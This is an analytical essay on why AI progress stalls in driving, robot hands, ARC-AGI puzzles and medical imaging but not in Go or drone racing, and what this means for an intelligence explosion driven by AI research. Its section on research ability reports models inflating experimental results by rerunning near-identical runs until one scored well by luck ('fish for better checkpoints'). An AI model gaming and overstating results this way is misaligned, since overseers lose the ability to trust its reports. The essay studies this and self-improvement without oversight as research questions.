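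The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow change does not imply that AI is a normal technology, because effects that are gradual at first need not stay gradual. But it concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

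## What separates the slow domains from the fast ones?

In all four slow fields, AI systems kept encountering situations that neither their training data nor a simulator covered. Progress took longest where they also had to handle nearly all of those situations correctly. Each of the other common explanations, such as the need for a body or a lack of money, has a clear counterexample.

The table compares the four slow fields with three faster ones. The entries are rough judgements.

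| Field | Physical | Training data | Simulator | Cost of an error | Feedback | Unfamiliar situations | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (slow) | Yes | Scarce for rare events | Weak on other drivers | Very high | Slow for serious crashes | Many | Very high |
| Robot hands (slow) | Yes | Scarce | Weak on contact | Usually low | Fairly quick | Many | Low until recently |
| Visual puzzles (slow) | No | A few examples per rule | Exact | None | Instant | Every puzzle | Low |
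| Medical images (slow) | No | Scarce for rare diseases | None | High | Can take years | Many | Moderate |
| Go (fast at the end) | No | Unlimited | Exact | None | After each game | Few | Moderate |
| Labelling photographs (fast) | No | Plentiful | Not needed | Low | Instant | Few beyond the data | Moderate |
| Drone racing (fast) | Yes | Unlimited in simulation | Good after correction | A broken drone | Instant | Few | Low |

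Whether a domain seems fast or slow depends partly on what people expected. Drone racing took six years from the first contest for self-flying drones, in 2016, to the first wins over champions. That is a year longer than the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles lasted. Progress on the puzzles seems slow because language models improved so much at other things in the meantime.

### Robots that beat athletes

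AI has beaten champion drone pilots, so physical tasks are not always slow domains. In drone racing, pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and steer it through a series of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h. At a 2016 contest, self-flying drones reached only 0.6 metres per second, slower than walking pace.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, the first self-flying drone to beat human champions using only its own sensors. Swift learned in a simulator, earning rewards for approaching the next gate and keeping it in view. The researchers then flew it on the real track and measured how its movements and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulation. They added these differences to the simulator and trained Swift further.

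Three human champions had a week to practise on the track. Swift won 15 of 25 races against them and set the fastest time by half a second. It had the advantage of reacting in 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and of sensing its own acceleration, but the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often.

Swift depended on the track looking the same as it had in training. The engineer Guido de Croon, in a commentary on the result quoted in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, said it still had to learn to handle things such as wind, changing light and other drones.

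De Croon's own team at Delft University of Technology entered a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where the organisers chose the hall and banned outside tracking equipment. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's drone, using a single camera, beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Its best time was 16.56 seconds, and the fastest human time in the knockout rounds was 19.14. The win was less decisive than those times suggest, because none of the three champions has a finishing time in the heats they lost to the drone, and the drone has none in the final.

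Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* that a human, Minchan Kim, won the next season's final in January 2026, beating another team's AI drone by five heats to four. The AI was very fast, but unlike Kim, it could not recover after clipping a gate. A researcher on the AI team said that unfamiliar lighting and disturbances from nearby drones could also disrupt it. AI drones are therefore faster than champions on a clean run but less robust.

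Table tennis adds a ball to hit and an opponent who looks for weaknesses. Engineers have built table tennis robots since the 1980s, so here too progress was fast only at the end. Sony's robot arm, Ace, won three of five matches against elite players in April 2025 but lost both matches against professionals, according to Nature Asia's *ロボット工学:卓球ロボットが鮮やかなプレーを披露* (2026).

A year later Ace was beating professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 it won at least one match against seven of the eight professionals it played. It won every match against Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th among women, and the Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano. It did worse against the four men, none of whom had ever ranked above 99th, and won half its matches or fewer against three of them. Hirano guessed that it would rank in the top ten among women and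 about 50th among men.

Ace's record probably overstates its skill slightly. Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires, and nearly all the players had never played Ace before. Ace also follows the game through nine cameras around the court, as Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) notes. Shiomi, the only player with two sessions, did no better in the second, but Sony AI may have improved the robot in between.

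Humanoid robots are much further behind. At an event in Beijing in August 2026, humanoids played table tennis using ten cameras around the table and none of their own, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) describes another humanoid that rallied with Zheng, a former tennis champion, fell on its back and got up again.

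These results show that AI can progress quickly on a physical task, but they provide little evidence about robot hands. A racing drone has to avoid touching anything, and a table tennis ball touches the racket for about a thousandth of a second. Neither robot has to hold an unfamiliar object without dropping or crushing it. Both sports also reward quick reactions, which machines have long been good at.

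### Danger and money

A sports robot can fail often and still be a champion, because it only has to beat its opponents. The racing drone Swift lost 40% of its races, and the most reliable of the networks that Bahnam and colleagues trained completed 88.4% of 43 flights. A driverless car has to avoid rare disasters, and average human drivers already complete more than 99.999% of miles without an injury crash.

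This is a large part of why driving took so long, but danger can't explain all four slow cases. A wrong answer to an ARC-AGI puzzle harms nobody, and dropping a shirt wastes a few seconds.

Lack of money explains even less. General Motors alone spent more than $10 billion on driverless taxis without success, while university teams built the winning drones. Money did help in some fields. In 2019 a new drone contest offered a $1 million prize and standard hardware, and the winner reached 9.2 metres per second, compared with a best of 2.5 in that year's older academic contests. Some of the difference probably came from the better hardware.

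### Data, simulators and feedback

Scarce data and poor simulators held back robot hands, but they can't explain the puzzles, which a computer can generate without limit.

Poker is another counterexample. A computer can simulate it exactly, mistakes do no harm, and every hand ends with a clear result. Yet programs for limit hold 'em took 18 years to get from above average to unbeatable. Even beating professionals, an easier standard, took about a decade. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a 2007 program called Polaris was the first to beat them, playing against a team of six.

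Poker programs lacked a good method. The one that eventually worked plays the game repeatedly, records how much better each alternative would have done, and shifts towards the choices that would have done better. Models also lacked a good method for ARC-AGI until researchers found ways for them to test possible solutions on each new puzzle. None of the seven factors in the table covers the need for a new method, and it is hard to predict how long finding one will take.

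Feedback better explains the slow progress on medical images. A radiologist who misses a small tumour may not find out for two years, or ever if the patient doesn't come back. Arvind Narayanan suggests in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that reliable checking may also explain the difference between chess and law. A chess program can play millions of games and learn who won each one, but nobody can instantly grade millions of legal arguments. Quick feedback was not enough for the puzzles, though. A program could check a proposed rule against the examples in a fraction of a second, but most systems before 2024 still failed.

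### Why unfamiliar situations fit best

A field is slow when developers cannot cover in training whatever the system will meet. In Go they can, even though it has more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe, because every position follows the same few rules. They can nearly do the same in drone racing, because the gates stay where they are. Flying a known track evidently takes only a small network. The one that steered the Delft drone had three layers of 64 units, or roughly 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about five billion in π0.7. A separate network found the gates in the camera image.

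This explanation could become circular if people called a situation unfamiliar only after a system had failed in it. Comparing settings within one field partly avoids that problem, because developers can see which setting is more varied before they test a system. It also holds much more constant than comparing driving with Go.

In most such comparisons, AI does better when conditions vary less. Robots do much better on repeated factory tasks than in strangers' homes, even with similar hands and training. The robot model that led in tidy simulated scenes failed almost completely once the software randomised them. AI does well on standardised mammograms but worse on a mixture of difficult scans. Waymo's taxis work in cities it has mapped, but have not yet been shown to work on snowy roads.

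Variety seems to cause a long stall when the data don't cover it and users won't tolerate the resulting failures. The photographs in the ImageNet contest were very varied, but programs reached the human level within about five years. Chatbots deal with an even wider range of questions. In both cases, huge amounts of data covered most of the variety, and people tolerated some mistakes. The data for the puzzles didn't cover their variety, but failures were tolerable, which may be why AI caught up with people on them sooner than it did in driving.

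### Does the age of a skill predict its difficulty?

Moravec argued that old skills are hard to build into machines because evolution has had so long to improve them. If that were right, a skill's age should predict when machines master it.

Moravec's paradox, the idea that older skills are harder for machines, poorly predicts which domains are slow. Animals have walked on legs for more than 350 million years, while primates have had grasping hands for perhaps 60 million. Walking should therefore be harder for robots than handling objects, but robots learned to walk first. Vision is older than either, yet programs matched people at labelling photographs in 2015. Narayanan adds in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the main ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec's book came out. Progress on ARC-AGI was slow even though it closely resembles an intelligence test, which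 Moravec gave as an example of something easy for computers.

A defender of the theory could answer that the puzzles draw on very old knowledge about objects, or that human hands have improved unusually fast. Both may be true, but if the theory can explain any result this way, it no longer predicts much.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, offers a better version of the paradox. A skill should be hard for machines if it is old and if being better at it helped our ancestors have more descendants. Communication is old, but being good at it is of little use when everyone else is bad at it, so evolution did not improve it much until humans came along. That would explain why computers exchange information far faster than people do.

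Nobody can directly measure how strongly evolution favoured a skill, so Erdil proposes looking at how much people differ in it after equal training. People should differ little in skills that evolution has already refined. A large gap between the typical person and the best therefore suggests that AI will master the skill early.

The rule that AI learns a task sooner when people's skill at it varies more fits drone racing. Nearly everyone can fold a towel, while few people could fly a drone like a champion even with practice, yet AI mastered drone racing first. The rule fits ARC-AGI less well. People's scores varied widely, and although some of that variation was luck, it still suggests that AI should have found the puzzles easy.

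Erdil also made forecasts, which are a fairer test than explanations of the past. In December 2024 he expected AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of research before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. So far this looks right, since AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and no robot is close to matching a skilled craftsperson. But software was already ahead in 2024, so extrapolating existing trends would have produced the same forecast.

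Narayanan thinks the paradox looks true only because researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other.

### METR's comparison of fields

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR tried a more systematic comparison. Its researchers took nine existing benchmarks with public scores, estimated how long each task takes a person, and calculated the 50% time horizon that would best explain each AI model's score. Where they had only an overall score, they assumed that success falls with task length about as steeply as it does on METR's own software tasks.

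Tesla's driver-assistance software needed a different method. The researchers used reports from Tesla drivers to estimate the average time between disengagements, when the driver takes over from the software. If these happen at random, every k minutes on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance falls to 50% when

t = k × ln(2) ≈ 0.69k

Software, mathematics contests and science questions all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Tesla's horizon doubled only about once every 20 months. At that rate a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with just over one year if the horizon doubles every four months.

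The Tesla figure is uncertain because drivers may use the software mainly where they expect it to work, and many disengagements do not prevent a crash. Karpathy's recollection of gaining two or three nines of reliability in five years would mean progress two to three times as fast as the figure implies. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the data needed for the same calculation.

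AI has also lagged at using a computer through its screen, which is neither physical nor especially dangerous. Time horizons there were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but they were growing about as fast, so AI can be far behind in a field without being stalled in it. In one of the two benchmarks, more than 75% of a sample of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. AI can therefore have trouble with seeing and pointing even when the task isn't physical.

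Progress on software has since sped up. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's 2026 estimates grew about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold. In August 2026, METR still referred readers to its earlier comparison for other fields.

### The trouble with hand-picked cases

METR's benchmarks probably make AI progress look too uniform and too fast. Benchmarks are easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, and researchers tend to build them for skills that AI is about to acquire. The four slow cases have the opposite bias because they were selected for being slow. Chollet designed ARC-AGI to expose what AI could not do, which partly explains why progress on it stalled.

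Seven cases are also too few to test seven explanations. If each yes-or-no entry in the table were decided by a coin toss, there would be up to a 19% chance that one factor, or a pair of factors, would perfectly separate the slow fields from the fast ones. The real risk of a false match is higher, because many entries are debatable and anyone who knows the outcomes can adjust the factors to fit them.

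The best available explanation is therefore that the slow domains combine unfamiliar situations with a low tolerance for failure, but this has not been well tested. The comparisons within fields are stronger evidence than the table. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to take a large random sample of tasks that AI cannot yet do, rate each on these factors now, and check in a few years which ones AI has mastered.

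## What do the slow domains imply about an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion could begin while robots are still bad at kitchen work, because AI research takes place almost entirely on computers. The slow domains are better evidence about what would happen after it began, since the effects would probably reach factories and homes much later than laboratories. Whether an explosion begins depends largely on whether AI can do the parts of research that are hard to check, and in 2026 it was still weak at those.

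### Driving as a lower bound

In May 2019 Brooks used the slow progress of driverless cars to argue that human-level AI was far off. Almost any adult can learn to drive, he reasoned, so an AI with general human abilities could drive too. Such an AI therefore can't arrive before cars that drive themselves anywhere, which Urmson had said would take 30 to 50 years to phase in. Brooks expected human-level AI to arrive much later than those cars. He predicted 2200, about a century later than the average answer in the writer Martin Ford's survey of 18 experts, which included Brooks.

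Some readers replied that cities could put beacons in the road or let cars communicate with one another. Brooks answered, correctly, that this would help the cars without making AI any more general.

Brooks's logic holds, but it concerns AI that can do everything a person can. An intelligence explosion needs only AI that is good at AI research, which doesn't involve driving. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, although no driverless taxi service had proved itself on snowy roads. If research speeds up first and the resulting AI then solves driving, human-level AI will still arrive no earlier than full self-driving, as Brooks said, but both could arrive soon.

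The slow cases show that AI's abilities are very uneven. AI is therefore unlikely to pass people at everything within a few months, as the idea of a narrow human band might suggest it would. This unevenness is much weaker evidence against a jump in one field.

### Is AI research a fast domain?

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers whether AI could improve AI enough for progress to keep accelerating even if computing power stayed fixed. Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation, and he and colleagues have argued that such a software-only explosion is plausible.

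AI research has much in common with the fast domains. Experiments are programs, and many return a score within hours. Researchers don't need a simulator because the systems they study already run on computers. Like the slow domains, AI research involves endless unfamiliar problems, but a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time.

Davidson describes a loop. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which raises total research effort, which produces more capable AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop must be. They start from algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. By their figures, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Progress in efficiency accelerates by itself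 if

a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Here a is the effect of past progress on the speed of new progress, b is the effect of AI capability on that speed, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. In most industries a is well below 1, because researchers find the easy ideas first. If a is 0.4, AI's contribution, b × c, has to exceed 0.6.

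Capability has no natural unit, so Cunningham and colleagues measure it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score for AI models. They calculate that an intelligence explosion requires each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents, so the feedback from AI capability to research was not yet strong enough, though it has been getting stronger.

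### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

The main reply to Davidson is that research also needs judgement, slow experiments and scarce chips. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on the site AI as Normal Technology, mentions limits on computing power and the need for real-world data. It adds that other obstacles may have gone unnoticed because they aren't slowing anything down yet.

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 90 of them 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, the other ten stay the same, and the project takes 10.9 days. The whole is therefore about nine times faster. In general,

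speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/k)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster it becomes.

| Share of work done 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole | Limit if that share took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

This assumes that no amount of fast work can make up for the slow part. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general limit for a fixed number of human researchers:

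maximum speed-up = (1 − p)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. Automating 90% of the work allows at most a tenfold speed-up if σ is 0, as in the table, and at most a hundredfold speed-up if σ is 0.5.

The remaining tenth matters less if researchers can automate or avoid it. Automating half of it raises the overall speedup from 9.2 to 16.8 times. Waymo avoided some of its hardest work by starting in cities without much snow. An AI researcher can similarly avoid an experiment by predicting its result. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the highest that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of that gap by October 2030.

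Researchers can't skip a slow step if it is the only way to find out whether the fast ones worked. For example, they can't be certain how a method behaves in a very large model until someone trains one.

Estimates of how far thinking can replace computing power differ widely. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that the two are strong substitutes in its basic model. In a version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is about 0, so better thinking achieves little without more computing power.

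Some methods also produce large gains only in large models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but makes runs 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Past progress came partly from such gains as training runs grew, so it overstates the progress researchers could make with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson thinks the overstatement is small, because companies probably measure their progress afresh every few months.

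### How good is AI at research?

Jaffe and Sherburn's main test measured how well models design experiments and interpret results, two parts of what researchers call taste. Models proposed experiments for eight new AI research tasks, and a separate AI wrote and ran the code so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best human attempt at each task.

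Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best experts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a person. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before then.

Their final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can both occur if progress on a task slows towards the end, because a slightly better researcher then reaches the same score many hours sooner. The three-month figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI is getting better at research in general.

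The tasks also suited AI, since each had a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result.

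None of 540 model submissions contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much, so the result is weak evidence that AI can't invent.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of invention, run by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better way to further train a model that had already learned from text. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither AI had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

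On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method slowed training, so it achieved 15% when given the same training time. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs until one did well by luck, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person would have to check all such work, which would remove much of the time saved. GPT-6 Astra had apparently memorised the human paper but still fell short of its result, so models had trouble both finding new ideas and carrying out known ones.

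The comparison is harsh because it uses a human method that worked well enough to publish. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably fail to match it too, though Epoch AI did not test any.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. They knew the problems well but may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample.

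Choosing what to work on is harder to test, because a good choice may take years to produce results. Anthropic instead compares the model's choices with human opinion, using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals for which experienced researchers had agreed on the better one. Another human researcher would still choose the same proposal only an estimated 77% of the time, so the right choice is often unclear.

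Tests of AI models support a partial stall. AI does well when a score shows whether an experiment worked, but much worse when it has to decide how to approach an open question or whether to believe a result. How much this would slow an intelligence explosion depends on what share of research requires such judgement, which nobody has measured well. Epoch AI has made a start by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating, from 0 to 5, how far AI automates each.

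Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what their trend would mean if it applied to research generally. In the AI Futures Model, an existing forecast, the chance that better research taste alone would set off ever-faster progress rises from 51% to 88%. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this feedback loop would sustain itself under most plausible assumptions, but only in a fully automated laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to people and more than about 30% goes to experiments, the loop doesn't sustain itself. So people could remain a bottleneck even after AI designs experiments better than they do.

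### Has research already sped up?

METR investigated Anthropic in 2026 with deep access to the company. According to the summary of its November report in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capability was growing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR concluded that AI probably caused most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

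Davidson thinks the report rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but not the idea that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later. The arithmetic above supports this view. Research can't double in speed if more than half of it is stuck at the old pace, so METR's figure rules out a bottleneck that large. But if only a tenth were stuck, research could still speed up nearly tenfold, so the bottleneck would hardly be noticeable yet.

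AI may also deserve less credit for the speed-up than METR gives it. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were still little help with research at the time. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, and the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that the company simply got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

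Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI's staff were using its coding agent more, but they also had more computing power, so OpenAI's account also leaves the cause of the increase unclear.

Another possible sign of acceleration is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures for the first time in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of 13 models, found that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year, after February 2026.

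Ordinary human research could explain this change. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied the ideas accumulated in that time all at once, and used computing power it could not exploit before. This would produce a sudden drop in loss even if AI had contributed nothing.

Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that by OpenAI's figures, loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet models improved greatly over that time. The reverse may have happened in 2026, when loss broke from its trend but two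 broader capability indices showed no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The loss data are therefore good evidence that progress can speed up suddenly, but poor evidence that AI caused the speedup. METR's investigation of Anthropic is more relevant to the cause because it examined how the company's research was changing.

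### Physical work as a limit on growth

Even if AI research speeds up sharply, the economy may not, because it depends on its slowest essential parts, which economists call weak links. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most valuable work requires. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones do not.

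Suppose a third of an economy's work happens at a computer and AI makes all of it free. If everyone who did that work moves to the other two thirds, output rises by half. This boom would end once everyone had moved. Further growth would depend on physical work, and no robot is yet close to matching a plumber or an electrician.

Davidson's side can reply that an explosion doesn't need a booming economy. AI could become far more capable inside a few data centres while output elsewhere hardly changed, and most of the danger that worries people would come from the AI itself. This is a good reply as long as existing chips are enough. If they aren't, people have to build chip factories and power stations, and that physical work limits AI research too.

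### How better software could speed up robots

Software progress would improve robots in several ways. AI researchers might find a learning method as efficient as a person's. AI can already build better simulators, as GPT-6 Astra did for robots that fitted gears and tightened bottle caps. It could also design hands with a better sense of touch, which Brooks considers the main thing missing. Better robots could then build chip factories and power stations, which would in turn help software progress.

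The number of robots would be one limit on the speed of an intelligence explosion. Closing Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap would take 877 million hours of recordings. At 20 hours a day, 10,000 robots would need 12 years to record that much, but a million robots would need only about six weeks. Growing from 10,000 robots to a million takes between six and seven doublings, which is nearly seven years if the number doubles every year, or 20 months if it doubles every three months. The need for factories, motors and raw materials makes the slower rate more realistic, at least until robots do much of the building. A better learning method would reduce the amount of data robots need.

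Testing is slow as well. More intelligence can't make a durability test run faster. Checking that a robot finger survives ten million bends takes 116 days at one bend a second. Engineers can test many designs side by side, but each new generation takes another 116 days unless they find a trustworthy shortcut. Robots that can injure people also need long safety trials, and customers may want to see years of results whatever the law requires.

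### Could the remaining stalls end suddenly?

Patel argues that general models bring common sense to each new field, which implies that the remaining stalls could end quickly. The best example is ARC-AGI-3, where models went from failing to scoring nearly perfectly within six months. Such jumps are hard to predict. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

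AI has progressed more gradually in the physical fields. Driverless taxis spread from one city to 14 in about six years, even though general models improved greatly over the same period. Robots built on these models are still unreliable in unfamiliar homes. General models have helped robots a lot, but so far they have not suddenly ended a stall in a physical field.

AI's partial stall in AI research is compatible with a later intelligence explosion, because removing a bottleneck can speed up research suddenly. Raising the share of the work that AI does 100 times faster from 90% to 99% makes the whole process more than five times as fast as before. If judgement makes up most of the remaining 10%, AI could stay weak at it for years, with research speeding up only moderately, and then improve enough within months to remove most of the delay.

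### What if the stalls were mostly about deployment?

In driving, robot hands and the puzzles, the main problem was that AI could not do the work. If law, cost and mistrust instead caused most of the delay, Brooks's argument would lose much of its remaining force. Machines would have reached the human level before the public noticed, so the arrival of driverless taxis would be a misleading guide to what AI could do.

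The evidence that AI lacks research judgement would be unaffected, because it comes from tests of research. The case for physical limits on growth would also hold, because even excellent robots would have to wait for permits, insurance and willing customers.

AI companies face few of these barriers when they use AI in their own research. They don't need a licence, they are their own customers, and they bear the losses from failed experiments themselves. Slow adoption in hospitals or on roads is therefore a poor reason to expect slow adoption in AI laboratories.

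Companies could still choose to create a barrier. Pachocki proposes that they agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and commit not to cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan is willing to work on shared measures and wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. But these limits would be voluntary, and a company falling behind its rivals would have a strong reason to abandon them.
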